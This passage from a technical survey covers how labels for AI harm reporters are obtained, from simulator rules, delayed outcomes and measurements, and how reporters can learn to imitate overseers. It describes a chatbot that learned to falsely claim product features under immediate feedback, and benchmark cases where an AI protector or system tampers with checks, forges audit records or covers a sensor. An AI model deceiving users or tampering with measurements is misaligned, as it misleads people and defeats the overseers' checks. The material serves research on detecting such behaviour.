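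For the rice, they left the world model unchanged and lowered the predicted probability of a spill at which the filter steps in. They used 50 recorded spills to choose thresholds that should let through about 12% of spills. The thresholds were 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the colour-only model. Both filters let the robot pour from a full bottle in 14% of trials. When the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the filter with touch allowed it in 60% of trials and the colour-only filter in 18%. Lowering the threshold can make a reporter safe even if it lacks the relevant information, but it then raises many false alarms.

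### When the latent state has lost the danger

There is no such remedy for some missing information, as Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, proved with a system of two numbers. The encoder keeps x₁ and discards x₂. Left alone, x₁ stays constant and x₂ grows exponentially from whatever value it started at. The true safety of the system is

h = (1 − x₁) − k x₂, with k > 0,

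and the system is unsafe when h is negative. Start once with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, and h stays at 1 forever. Start again with x₂ slightly above zero, and h eventually falls below any limit. The latent state is 0 throughout both runs, and the world model predicts it perfectly, so its prediction error gives no warning. No reporter that reads only the latent state and the actions can distinguish the safe run from the unsafe one, whatever labels it was trained on.

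Mootz and colleagues also showed that a reporter can allow for the worst case with a fixed safety margin if x₂ shrinks over time instead of growing, or if x₂'s effect on safety levels off. The margin has to cover how much true safety varies among the physical states that the encoder maps to the same latent state.

An encoder can also discard a danger that is plainly visible in the image. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, demonstrated this with a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze. In each episode they placed one block at random in the maze, where the camera could see it. An action counted as a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards. They compared three ways of using the labels:

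- a classifier trained on the latent state of an unchanged world model, which is the usual design for a harm reporter;
- a world model trained to predict the safety labels as well as the next latent state;
- a separate encoder trained on the safety labels alone, which reads the images itself and leaves the world model unchanged.

To measure how much a filter must refuse when it relies on each latent state, they grouped similar latent states and actions into cells. If a cell contains both safe and hazardous cases, a filter that makes one decision per cell can't refuse the hazards without refusing the safe cases too. The *overlap* is the share of safe cases that fall in these mixed cells. They then trained a filter on each latent state, which could also distinguish cases within a cell, and set its threshold so that it would accept about 2% of hazards.

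| | Classifier on world model | Labels added to world model | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Hazards from the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of all episodes ended in contact with a wall and 11% in contact with the block. The separate encoder's filter cut these figures to 6% and 1%.

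The most revealing test used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, which made the same action hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the unchanged world model gave the same decision for both scenes in every pair. It accepted about 2% of hazards overall, as designed, but 15.3% of those caused by the block. A reporter can therefore meet its overall error target and still miss a class of damage. This is a serious problem if that class consists of the disagreement cases.

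The separate encoder distinguished 86% of the pairs and is a better detector of visible hazards. But it bypasses the world model's latent state, so a harm reporter that used it couldn't reveal what the world model predicts, including damage that the image doesn't show. These results also come from one maze and one world model.

### Hiding damage on purpose

Developers control both the state of a simulated world and what its cameras show, so they can create as many disagreement cases as they like. They change the renderer so that a variable the damage rule uses, such as temperature, has no visible effect, and keep labelling from the state. In these cases d(s) is 1, but an overseer who sees only the images would answer 0.

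Kim and colleagues built a simulated version of the wax experiment in which a vehicle warms up inside a hot disc and cools down outside it. The vehicle fails if its heat exceeds 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The colour image doesn't show the heat while the vehicle is inside the disc, and an overheated vehicle looks burnt only after it leaves. An infrared image shows the heat at all times. The researchers generated 4,000 episodes with random driving and labelled them using the true heat.

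They then started the vehicle at low heat inside the disc and let a filter control it. The filter with infrared images accelerated out of the disc before the vehicle overheated. The filter with only colour images stopped the vehicle inside the disc, where it overheated without looking burnt. In effect, the colour-only filter avoided only the visible signs of failure, even though every label was correct.

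The colour-only filter's latent state lacked the current heat, and the only reliable sign of overheating was the burnt appearance. The filter therefore behaves as if it had been trained to satisfy a person watching the colour images. A developer could not tell from behaviour alone whether a reporter had copied an overseer or lacked the information.

A test can separate these explanations only if the damage is hidden from the overseer but present in the latent state. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, a developer could give the world model both kinds of image and the overseer only the colour ones. The latent state would then contain the heat, since the classifier identified the current safety label with an F1 score of 0.981 when given both images. A vehicle overheating inside the disc would be a disagreement case, and labels from the true heat would count every "no damage" answer as an error.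 A reporter trained on the overseer's verdicts could learn not to report damage until the vehicle left the disc. The pairs of maze scenes offer a useful check before such a test, because they show whether the latent state contains the hidden variable.

Even a large set of hidden cases covers only the kinds of concealment developers thought to build. A reporter that learns to detect hidden heat may still fail to detect a swapped diamond.

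### Where damage rules fall short

Somebody has to decide what counts as damage. Under the 1-radian rule, a block that leans 35° from upright against its neighbour counts as fallen, but a badly scratched block that is still standing does not. Mootz and colleagues changed their definition during the maze project. They trained all their encoders and classifiers on labels that did not count contacts during the pushes on the ball, then evaluated them on labels that did.

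*ManiPhysicsBench* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) criticises OopsieVerse for using hand-set damage criteria that are the same wherever the robot grips an object. ManiPhysicsBench instead calculates a separate threshold for each grip. After a simulated run, a physics solver uses the recorded contact points, the object's shape and published measurements of its material to calculate how much force the object could withstand at those points. The eggshell model predicted the breaking loads measured in separate laboratory tests to within 8–21%. Calculated thresholds are easier to check than hand-set criteria, but they still depend on assumptions, such as standard silicone pads on the gripper.

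Balaji and colleagues chose their simpler rule because detailed fracture calculations need material properties that robotics simulators don't usually provide, and because they wanted a rule that would work in more than one simulator.

Labels computed from a simulator's state miss any damage that the simulator has no variable for. Most robotics simulators treat objects as rigid bodies, which neither bend nor break, so a robot can grip an egg hard enough to crush a real one and still get credit for moving it. OopsieVerse runs in two simulators but can detect damage from heat and liquids in only one of them, because the other doesn't track temperatures or fluids. In iGibson 2.0, an older household simulator, the developers gave temperatures only to objects where they considered temperature relevant, such as food. Stanford's *Extended States and Logic States* gives a table as an example of an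 object without a temperature. If a robot puts a hot pan on that table, a rule based on temperature has no value to check, so the label is 0.

People in a simulation follow a script. In Tabbara and colleagues' driving task, the vehicle ahead followed its lane under a simple fixed controller. A rule can detect that a robot has struck a simulated pedestrian, but a startled pedestrian will step into the road only if a programmer wrote that reaction. Similarly, distress can be labeled only if the simulator has a variable for it.

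Some kinds of damage are too hard to define with a rule. Nakamura and colleagues also tested their filter on a real robot that picked up an open bag of Skittles. They considered a spill extremely difficult to define mathematically, even with full knowledge of the state, so people labelled the images by hand. The filter reduced the number of runs with a spill from 11 out of 15 to 4 when used with a controller that tended to grasp the wrong end of the bag.

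### Transfer to a different world

The filter trained on Skittles still worked on a bag of a different colour, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which were stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to the Skittles bags, but the world model had not learned how they would move. A reporter trained in simulation could fail in the same way when real objects behave differently from simulated ones.

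In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested this with a simulated car. They trained a world model and a filter on 1,500 labelled runs, then added a slippery area in which the car travelled 1.5 times as fast. The world model kept predicting the old speed, so existing filters intervened too late and the car hit an obstacle. One of these filters treated disagreement among several trained predictors as a warning, but the predictors agreed with one another and were all wrong. Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each predicted latent state with the one the encoder infers from the next image, and becomes more cautious as the difference grows. It intervened early enough to avoid the collision.

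Gaps in the training data can cause similar errors without any change in the physics. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a world model whose training data never showed a car entering a certain forbidden area. In the model's predictions, a car that entered the area jumped to a safe place. In a separate test, a simulated robot had to pull the middle block from a stack of three. An ordinary latent safety filter reduced failures from 41% to 30%, and one that treated unfamiliar predictions as dangerous reduced them to 20%. The share of runs that ended with the task unfinished rose from 1% to 8%.

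In these cases, the reporter's answer is honest but not truthful, because it matches the world model's mistaken prediction of no damage. More labels from the original simulation would not correct that prediction. Transfer can still succeed. Balaji and colleagues found that policies trained with their simulated damage signal also behaved more safely on a real robot.

### When the reporter learns the rule instead of the harm

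A simulator label is the output of a rule r applied to the simulator's state s, and r(s) matches the true damage d(s) only if the rule is right. A reporter that predicts r(s) is an evaluation simulator that imitates a program instead of a person. Whether training favours the evaluation simulator over the direct translator depends on what errors the rule makes.

The rule may ignore some damage that the simulator represents. For example, the rule checks whether the red blocks have fallen, but the robot also knocks a bowl off the table. The latent state shows the bowl falling, but the label for this damage is always 0, so the reporter can learn the mistake, and training rewards the reporter for ignoring bowls.

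If the simulator doesn't represent the damage at all, the reporter's input includes only the events that would cause it. For example, when water pours over a simulated laptop and leaves it unaffected, the label is 0. This label is correct in the simulated world, but it trains the reporter to treat pouring water on a laptop as safe, which is harmful when developers use the reporter with a world model of real laptops.

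Finally, the rule may match the harm in every training episode but not in other situations. Developers who care about breakage might train only on tall glass objects that always break when they topple. A reporter that detects toppling would then get the same score as one that detects breakage, and which one training produces would depend on which is simpler or faster to compute. A reporter that detects toppling would give no warning when a robot crushed an upright glass.

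Rules have one advantage over human judges, which is that they won't necessarily miss damage that looks fine to people. But a planner could still find plans that a rule scores wrongly. In OopsieVerse's formula, a load just below the threshold does no damage however long it lasts, so a plan that squeezes a paper cup at that load for an hour would get a perfect score.

Park and colleagues offer some indirect evidence about how far a learned rule extends. They retrained a robot controller, replacing plain "open" and "close" commands with grip settings calculated from each object's physical limits. The controller adapted its grip more to the object and completed more tasks without causing damage. But it completed fewer tasks overall, and its gentler handling generalised only to a limited extent.

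## Labels from outcomes observed later

A hindsight label records what happened after a system carried out a plan. Developers can produce one without a simulator or a prediction of what the plan will do. But they have to decide how long to wait, what to check and which action to attribute the outcome to, and a poor decision puts errors into the labels.

### From plan to label

Producing a hindsight label takes five steps:

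1. At time t, the planner proposes a sequence of k actions.
2. The world model predicts the latent state that should follow, ẑₜ₊ₖ, and the developers store it.
3. The robot carries out the actions.
4. Sensors or inspectors look for damage during an observation window of length W.
5. When the window closes, the developers attach the result to the stored latent state.

In the formula y = c(o′), o′ therefore covers everything observed between t + k and t + k + W. The reporter never receives o′, so it has to predict the result of the check from ẑₜ₊ₖ alone.

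Zheng and colleagues built a grasp monitor whose predictions cover only the half second before the gripper closes and the half second after. The robot then completes the grasp, and its success or failure becomes the label for that prediction. Roughly 250 labelled attempts were enough to train and test the probe for each kind of grasp. A rejected plan normally has no outcome and therefore no label. To get outcomes for grasps that the monitor would have aborted in the live trials, the researchers had the robot pause for five seconds with its gripper open and then continue.

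Because the label describes the real outcome, the reporter can also learn to correct for the world model's systematic mistakes. Suppose the world model predicts a firm grip on wet cups, which usually slip. If the latent state shows that the cup is wet, the reporter can learn to answer "failure" despite this prediction. Its answer is then more accurate than a direct translator's, which would repeat the world model's mistake.

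### What waiting adds

A person who judges a plan in advance has to predict its consequences and then decide whether they are harmful. Hindsight removes the need to predict. Hindsight labels resolve disagreement cases in which the damage is invisible at first but becomes visible before the observation window ends. For example, a cup with a hairline crack looks fine on the shelf but leaks when somebody fills it. An overseer who saw the cup on the shelf would have answered "no damage", but the hindsight label is "damage", which favours the direct translator over the human simulator.

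Waiting to label an outcome doesn't help if the later check relies on the same misleading appearance. For example, if a fake diamond looks real on camera, a month of footage is no better than a minute for detecting the fake.

### How long to wait

Suppose a robot connects 1,000 washing machines. In 20 homes it leaves a joint that seeps behind the wall, although the joint looks sound. The first stain appears after 60 days on average, and the delays follow an exponential distribution, so the share of stains that appear within W days is

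1 − e^(−W/60).

For a 30-day window this is 39%, so eight of the 20 seeping joints get the label "damage" and 12 get "no damage". If the latent state represents the seepage, these labels favour the human simulator by 12 to eight, like those from the sensor with the loose wire. The labels favour the direct translator only if the window is longer than the median delay of 42 days.

A longer window also picks up damage that the robot didn't cause. Suppose 2% of homes develop an unrelated water stain each month:

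| Window | Seeping joints labelled "damage" (of 20) | Sound joints labelled "damage" (of 980) | Wrong labels in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 8 | 20 | 32 |
| 90 days | 16 | 58 | 62 |
| 180 days | 19 | 112 | 113 |

The 180-day labels contain more than three times as many errors as the 30-day labels, but they are much better for training an honest reporter. The direct translator now disagrees with one label on the seeping joints, while the human simulator disagrees with 19. The unrelated stains count equally against both, because both answer "no damage" for a sound joint. This holds only if the unrelated stains are unpredictable. If they occur mostly in old buildings, a reporter can match the labels better by predicting damage in every old building.

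Online advertisers have a similar problem, since a customer may click today and buy next week. As *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (2020) puts it, a positive case gets the wrong label when the elapsed time, E, is shorter than the delay, D. For damage, this means

P(label is 0) = P(no damage) + P(damage, but D > E).

*Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2023) describes several remedies. One gives more weight to confirmed positives and less to negatives that may still turn positive. Another treats labels older than a certain age as correct and uses them to adjust the rest, which fits the approach of *Learning Classifiers under Delayed Feedback with a Time Window Assumption* (2020). With the 30-day window, each of the eight confirmed leaks would count about 2.5 times, bringing the total back to 20.

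But to calculate that weight, developers must know that 39% of stains appear within 30 days, so they must have followed some leaks for much longer. If damage takes ten years to appear and the robots have been in use for two, they have no data to estimate the delay.

In robot experiments the window is often a time limit, so the length of a run can reveal its label. *SAFE* (2025), which trains failure detectors on the internal features of robot controllers, used a simulator that stops a run when the robot succeeds and counts the run as a failure if time runs out. Failed runs were therefore always the longest, and a detector that only measured elapsed time would have scored perfectly. To prevent this, *SAFE* compared all runs of a task at the same length.

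### Which action gets the blame

Many data sets have one label per run, which is applied to every step. In *Foresight*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a failure detector with such labels on a world model's latent states. In their longest household tasks, successful runs averaged 8,557 steps. If a robot dropped a plate at step 6,000 of a run that long, the 5,999 steps before it would also be labeled as failure.

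Those labels are correct if the reporter has to predict whether the run will end in failure. But a planner at step 100 needs a report of which possible actions make failure more likely, and the label mixes the effect of the action taken then with the effects of everything the robot did afterwards. Averaging over many runs removes the effect of unrelated accidents but not of a controller's habitual mistakes, so a reporter may learn that a harmless action is dangerous because one controller usually makes a mistake later.

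Zhang and colleagues' tests on real robots suggest that this matters. A detector trained on runs by a controller called π0.5 scored 0.94 on runs by another, ACT. A detector trained on ACT's runs scored only 0.56 on π0.5's, close to chance. The researchers suggest that π0.5 sometimes misses an object and comes back for it, and a detector that has never seen such a recovery may mistake it for failure.

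Outcome labels also hide near misses. If a robot goes wrong but recovers, the run has a successful outcome, so an ordinary outcome label marks even the bad stretch as normal. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026, *FailureSpot*) went frame by frame through 500 simulated runs for each of three controllers, marking when the robot first clearly went wrong and when it recovered, if it did.

Their detector used these detailed labels for 15% of the runs from the training tasks. At identifying failing moments on new tasks, it scored 0.905 for one controller, compared with 0.766 for a similar detector trained on whole-run labels. The improvement was smaller for the second controller (0.858 against 0.819), and the third showed none. Part of the gain came from an earlier step, in which Ma and colleagues trained the detector to recognise frozen or erratic movements. Without that step, the detector scored 0.618 for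 the first controller with the same number of detailed labels.

Developers can avoid much of the attribution problem by labelling one short action at a time, as Zheng and colleagues did. In one test, they kept the images from a successful grasp but replaced the planned actions with those from a failed attempt. The predicted probability of failure rose in most cases for all four kinds of grasp, so the probe was responding to the proposed action as well as the scene. However, a label that covers only half a second after contact misses delayed harm, such as a leak that takes two months to show.

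### FARM and its outcome labels

Pei and colleagues also used whole-run labels for their reporter, FARM, with 1 for a failed task and 0 for a successful one. The main data set contains 178 successes and 172 failures. During training, the program picks a task at random, then a run, then a step, so that long runs don't dominate. The reporter scores each step, and the highest score so far is the run's current risk.

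The score of 0.857 reported earlier was for complete histories. The score was 0.751 after a quarter of the history and 0.816 after three quarters. Most of the relevant information was present before the world model made its prediction. A reporter that read the predictor's input scored 0.831, so prediction added less than 0.03.

The reporter did much worse outside its training tasks. On three new tasks it scored 0.657, slightly below a method that uses no failure labels and only checks whether a controller's successive plans agree (0.683). Retraining with 35 labelled runs per new task raised the score to 0.758. On 778 real runs by a Franka robot arm, the original reporter scored 0.516, close to chance. Retraining on labelled runs from that robot raised its score to 0.758. Developers may therefore have to collect new outcomes whenever the task or the robot changes.

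FARM's labels also record task failure, not damage. A robot that puts the mug in the microwave but knocks a glass off the shelf would be labeled a success, while one that stalls without damaging anything would be labeled a failure. The results are good evidence that latent states contain information about outcomes. A system that reports harm would need the same kind of training, but with labels from a check for damage.

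### Damage that no sensor records

Waiting longer doesn't reveal damage that the check doesn't measure. If developers inspect a kitchen only with cameras, they will label a gas leak "no damage" however long they wait. Because this omission is predictable, training favours an evaluation simulator that predicts what the cameras will show. Adding other types of sensor reduces the problem, as long as the AI system hasn't interfered with their readings.

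An instrument's reading also differs from a person's later opinion. The reading from a moisture meter in the wall doesn't depend on how the wall looks. Somebody still has to choose the level that counts as damage, but the same level then applies to every home. If an inspector looks at the wall and decides that it seems dry, the label is a human judgment, h(o′, a), made with later evidence. Training on this label rewards the reporter for predicting what the inspector will conclude.

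For *SAFE*, people marked failure times by watching recordings after the runs had ended. They found the time of failure clear when an object broke or the robot moved dangerously. It was ambiguous when the robot froze, since it might have recovered, or when it repeatedly tried to grasp an object and missed.

A label from an AI judge is still an opinion rather than a measurement. In *RoboWorld* (2026), a model that graded videos of robot tasks tended to grade more leniently than people did. GPT-4o gave scores of 4 and 5 out of 5 to some videos in which the scene had barely changed.

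### RLHS: feedback before and after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested how much hindsight improves people's judgments. They trained chatbots to advise customers, such as someone who needs a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot knows the features of three products, and the customer has to ask about them. The customer judges the chatbot either straight after the conversation (ordinary feedback) or after choosing a product and learning how the choice turned out (hindsight feedback).

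A customer who buys nothing has a true utility of 0, and one who buys a product without the required feature has −1. Otherwise, the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, a customer who pays $1,600 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one costs $1,200 has a utility of 0.75.

A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customers during training and also simulated the outcomes. The table shows results for a smaller model, Llama-2-7b, trained with a standard reinforcement learning method. Satisfaction scores range from −1 to 1.

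| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After outcomes simulated by the large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

When trained on immediate feedback, the chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Customers were very happy with the chatbot but usually bought the wrong product. Feedback given in hindsight did not reward such claims.

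The hindsight in the table is *partial*, meaning the customer receives only limited information about the outcome. With *oracle* hindsight, the customer receives full information. Partial hindsight narrowed the gap between satisfaction and utility, and oracle hindsight aligned the two.

Partial hindsight can miss a loss that is visible only with information about a product the customer didn't buy. In one conversation, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, which both a $950 model and a $770 model had. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only the $950 model was suitable. The customer bought it, found that the racks were adjustable and had no reason to complain, although the other model would have met the same need for $180 less.

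Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots on 200 people. Just after the conversation, participants rated the chatbot trained on immediate feedback 3.74 out of 5 and the one trained with partial hindsight 3.69. Once buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. True utility was −0.16 for the first chatbot and 0.43 for the second, and the regret rates were 64% and 23%. An overseer's immediate approval would have barely distinguished the two chatbots.

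The researchers also proved a result about the length of the window. If γ is the factor by which each further step into the future reduces an outcome's weight, then stopping after N steps changes the comparison between two policies by at most

γ^(N+1) (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With daily steps, γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, a 30-day window allows an error of up to 73, out of a maximum total of 100. A one-year window allows 2.5. The limit shrinks because late outcomes count for less, so it offers little reassurance to someone who considers damage next year as bad as damage today.

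### When a model supplies the hindsight

RLHS used simulated outcomes, which avoids exposing people to real harm but makes the labels depend on the simulating model. Liang and colleagues argue that this is still better than immediate feedback, where customers judge by what they believe after the conversation and the chatbot can change those beliefs. The simulated outcome comes from a world model that doesn't see the conversation, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting it. A chatbot trained on less accurate simulations from its own model still achieved positive utility.

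Harm labels taken from videos generated by existing robot world models would tend to miss failures. *DreamTrue* (2026) tested world models on 240 action sequences, with people judging the generated videos. Existing models often showed the robot completing a grasp that had really failed. On the trend line fitted to their results, a controller that truly succeeded 10% of the time would appear to succeed about 18% of the time in the videos. The average error in success rates was 12.9 percentage points, which an improved model reduced to 7.1.

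Other results are more encouraging. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), a world model predicted the outcomes of 540 real runs by six robot controllers, and GPT-5 judged the videos. The predicted success rates correlated closely with the real ones (r = 0.983). But a success rate can be right even if many individual labels are wrong, when false successes and false failures cancel out. *WorldFailBench* (2026) is a more relevant test for this purpose because it examines whether a world model reproduces the kind of error a robot makes and the conditions under which the robot starts to fail.

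If the same world model supplies both the reporter's latent states and the simulated outcomes used to label them, the labels can't expose that model's mistakes. When it wrongly predicts that a cup will survive, the simulated outcome is an intact cup and the label is "no damage". Liang and colleagues' argument doesn't apply to a planner, because their chatbot couldn't influence the simulation's errors, whereas a planner's search tends to find plans that exploit them. Simulated hindsight from the same model would label those plans safe.

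## Labels from measurements that the agent can tamper with

Measurement tampering occurs when an AI system makes measurements show a good result even though the real result is bad. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that runs a power plant and hacks the electricity meters instead of generating electricity. A household robot might similarly cover a moisture sensor before flooding the floor.

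Tampering is part of the agent's plan, so the plans that get wrong labels are the ones that do damage and hide it. A badly placed sensor or a check made too early can also miss damage, but only by accident.

A developer who labels episodes using the covered sensor's readings marks the flooded floor "no damage", and the episode becomes a training example of a safe plan. If the latent state represents that the sensor is covered, the error is predictable, and training favours an evaluation simulator that predicts "no damage" whenever the plan includes covering the sensor. If the developers also reward the robot for dry readings, they reward it for covering the sensor, and it becomes more likely to do so again.

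Discarding the false labels would solve the problem, but the developers don't know which ones they are.

### Trusted and untrusted episodes

Roger and colleagues built a benchmark for this problem. Each example has three parts: a text that describes some actions, several yes-or-no measurements of the result, and the true result. A positive measurement indicates a good result, so it corresponds to the label "no damage".

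The *trusted set* contains easy examples that developers understand well enough to rule out tampering, so every measurement matches the truth. The *untrusted set* covers a wider range of harder examples, some of which involve tampering. Developers might get such a split if they first trained a system to imitate people, whose actions they can follow, and then used reinforcement learning to raise its measured success. They would understand the early episodes but perhaps not the later ones.

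An untrusted example whose measurements are all positive is a *real positive* if the result is good and a *fake positive* if it isn't. A detector has to tell the two apart without any true labels from the untrusted set.

The researchers score a detector by its *Real vs Fake AUROC*, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen real positive a higher score than a randomly chosen fake one. For example, if two real positives score 0.9 and 0.6 and two fakes score 0.7 and 0.2, the real one scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a result below 0.5 means the detector tends to score the fakes higher. The metric excludes examples with a negative measurement, because those already look bad.

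Roger and colleagues withheld the true labels from the detectors but trained a comparison model on them. That model's score is the ceiling, an estimate of how well a detector could do with the same features and perfect labels.

### A diamond in a Python list

The simplest dataset represents the SmartVault as short computer programs. The vault is a list that starts with one diamond. A protector, which represents the AI system, and a robber each run some code. Three checks then record the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness (both are 5 for a diamond), and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the contents.

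If the protector does nothing and the robber takes the diamond, all three checks are negative. In one of the fake positives, the protector gets there first:

| Action | What the vault holds | Shine | Hardness | Printed contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Diamond | 5 | 5 | Diamond |
| Protector makes the shine check always return 5 | Diamond | 5 | 5 | Diamond |
| Protector puts a very hard rock at the front of the list | Rock, diamond | 5 | 5 | Diamond |
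| Protector makes the vault always print "Diamond" | Rock, diamond | 5 | 5 | Diamond |
| Robber removes the last item | Rock | 5 | 5 | Diamond |

The measurements never change, although the diamond is gone. The hardness reading is still correct, because the rock is that hard. If the protector had only added the rock, the hardness check would have been positive and the other two negative.

A program assembled the examples from 29 easy action templates, which never fool all the checks, and 76 hard ones. The training data contain 5,000 trusted examples and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted examples, 40% are real positives, 10% are fake positives, 35% have only negative measurements and 15% have mixed measurements. A developer who labels by the measurements would therefore accept 10,000 untrusted examples as good, including 2,000 fakes.

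A language model receives each program without its output and learns to predict the three measurements. It therefore serves as the world model, and its internal features correspond to the latent state. A detector that uses those features can evaluate a plan before anyone carries it out, which a harm reporter must also do.

### Stories, edited texts and computer functions

The other three datasets have the same structure but use different kinds of text:

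| Dataset | True result | Measurements | Example of a fake positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated stories | An AI system meets a profit target | What an auditor finds on the bank's website, by phoning the bank and in the transaction records | The system forges the website, the call and the records |
| Text properties | A text meets a given condition, such as containing an example | Whether an edited version contains positive emotions, predictions and a reference to a film | Other conditions trigger edits that add the same features |
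| Function correctness | A computer function does what its description asks | Results of 5 to 10 tests | A function meant to add two numbers doubles the first, and the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 |

GPT-4 wrote the plans in the stories, judged what the auditor would find and decided whether the money was really there, so even the "true" labels are one model's judgments. Some stories make the task harder by describing honest money-making schemes that sound like tampering because they involve hacking or forgery. In others, outside hackers try to convince the auditor that a successful system has failed.

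The text-properties dataset is highly artificial, as Roger and colleagues admit. The function-correctness dataset is closest to a problem that programmers have today, but its fake positives are wrong functions that happen to pass the tests without interfering with them.

### How the detectors work

The simplest baseline is to train a language model on only the trusted set to predict whether all measurements will be positive. Every label is correct, but the model can learn to predict either whether the diamond is present or whether the measurements are all positive, because the two always agree in that set.

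Another baseline uses the measurement predictor, which has learned from both sets. It may be slightly more confident about real positives than about fakes, but this difference shrinks as it gets better at predicting the measurements. A third baseline freezes the predictor and trains a new probe on its features, using only trusted examples. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case* treats tampering detection as a form of weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong student learns from a supervisor that makes mistakes.

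The other methods try to extract more from the untrusted set.

*Probing for inconsistent measurements*, which Roger and colleagues call probing for evidence of tampering, uses failed tampering attempts. If the shine check is positive and the hardness check negative, somebody has probably interfered. The researchers train a probe to separate these mixed examples from trusted ones, using only those two groups. They then apply it to untrusted examples whose measurements are all positive. The method works if the predictor represents tampering in much the same way whether the tampering succeeds on every sensor or only some.

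*Dirtiness probing* needs no failed attempts. It trains a probe to tell trusted positives from untrusted positives, which include both real and fake ones. Both differ from the trusted examples, but the fakes may differ more. If so, the probe will rate the fakes as more likely to be untrusted.

*Probing after concept erasure* (PACE) first removes from the features the information about whether all measurements will be positive. It finds the average features of the untrusted examples with all-positive measurements and subtracts the average for those with at least one negative measurement. If n is this difference, scaled to length 1, each feature vector v becomes

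v − ⟨v, n⟩ n,

where ⟨v, n⟩ measures how far v points in the direction n. A new probe then learns from the trusted set what is left.

A two-number example shows why this can work. The first number is 1 if all measurements will be positive, and the second is 1 if the diamond is there. Real positives are (1, 1), fakes are (1, 0), and negatives, which have neither a diamond nor a positive measurement, are (0, 0). With four real positives to every fake, the average of the real and fake positives together differs from the average negative by (1, 0.8). Erasing that difference leaves one direction, along which real positives are at 0.16, negatives at 0 and fakes at −0.62. A probe that has learned from trusted examples to score real positives above negatives will therefore score fakes lowest. Real positives would be at 0 if the data had no fakes, leaving the probe nothing to learn from, and at 0.45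 if fakes were as common as real positives. Roger and colleagues likewise found that PACE beat the other probes on the vault when fakes were common relative to real positives.

*Exclusion fine-tuning* retrains the network. One set of outputs predicts each measurement separately and learns from all the data. A combined output predicts whether all measurements will be positive, and it is trained without the untrusted examples in which they all were. The hope is that the network computes "the diamond is there" and "somebody has tampered" as separate features. The combined output would then learn to use the diamond feature, and its training data would include no examples in which tampering alone makes every measurement positive.

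### Results against the ceiling

The researchers used a different predictor for each dataset, choosing the smallest model that could predict the measurements accurately:

| | Vault | Stories | Text properties | Function correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the predictor | 350 million | 1.4 billion | 7 billion | 2 billion |
| AUROC for individual measurements | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
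| Inconsistent measurements | 0.93 | Best method | Best method | No gain over baselines |
| Dirtiness probing | 0.91 | Beat baselines | Beat baselines | No gain |
| Concept erasure (PACE) | Beat baselines | Beat baselines | No gain reported | No gain |
| Exclusion fine-tuning | 0.89 | Poor | No gain | No gain |
| Ceiling from true labels | Above all methods | Almost perfect | Well above all methods | Low, but well above all methods |

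The scores for the four methods and the ceiling are Real vs Fake AUROCs. Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about the gap to the ceiling for the vault. They say that every method falls well short of it when they discuss the results, but that four methods come close to it when they summarize the datasets.

On the stories, probes trained only on trusted examples scored well below 0.5, meaning they tended to rate fakes above real successes. Some feature that went with success in the simple trusted stories went with tampering in the harder ones. A reporter trained on correct labels for clear cases can therefore be worse than guessing at detecting tampering in harder cases.

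The vault detectors did about as well on action templates that were not in their training data. The researchers could also choose a sensible threshold without true labels by assuming that the scores came from two overlapping bell curves, one for fakes and one for real positives. When they aimed to let through 5% of the fakes, they let through 3.8% with the inconsistency probe and 3.5% with the dirtiness probe. However, replacing common code words with random letters made little difference to the results, which suggests that the model relied more on patterns in the generated programs than on an understanding of Python.

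In one variant especially relevant to harm reporters, the researchers added a passage to each story stating whether the auditor's measurements would disagree and whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. The inconsistency probe then failed. It could separate its training examples by whether the auditor would find evidence, and the auditor would find none if a forgery succeeded. So a method designed to expose tampering can produce an evaluation simulator if the predictor already represents what the overseer will notice. Training a whole model afresh on the same labels worked much better, with some versions reaching 0.90 to 0.95. Roger and colleagues suggest that learning to predict the untrusted measurements had made the original predictor sensitive to what the auditor would find.

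### Why function correctness resisted every method

The predictor for this dataset was weak. It scored only 0.77 at predicting test results, even though its input included the tests, and a probe trained on true labels also did badly at recognising correct functions. The predictor's features contained little information about whether a function was correct, so a detector could recover little from them.

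Mixed test results, unlike mixed readings in the vault, can also come from ordinary bugs. A function that mishandles negative numbers will fail one test and pass the others without any tampering. In the untrusted set, 45% of functions passed some tests and failed others, so a probe for inconsistent measurements mostly learns to recognise such bugs.

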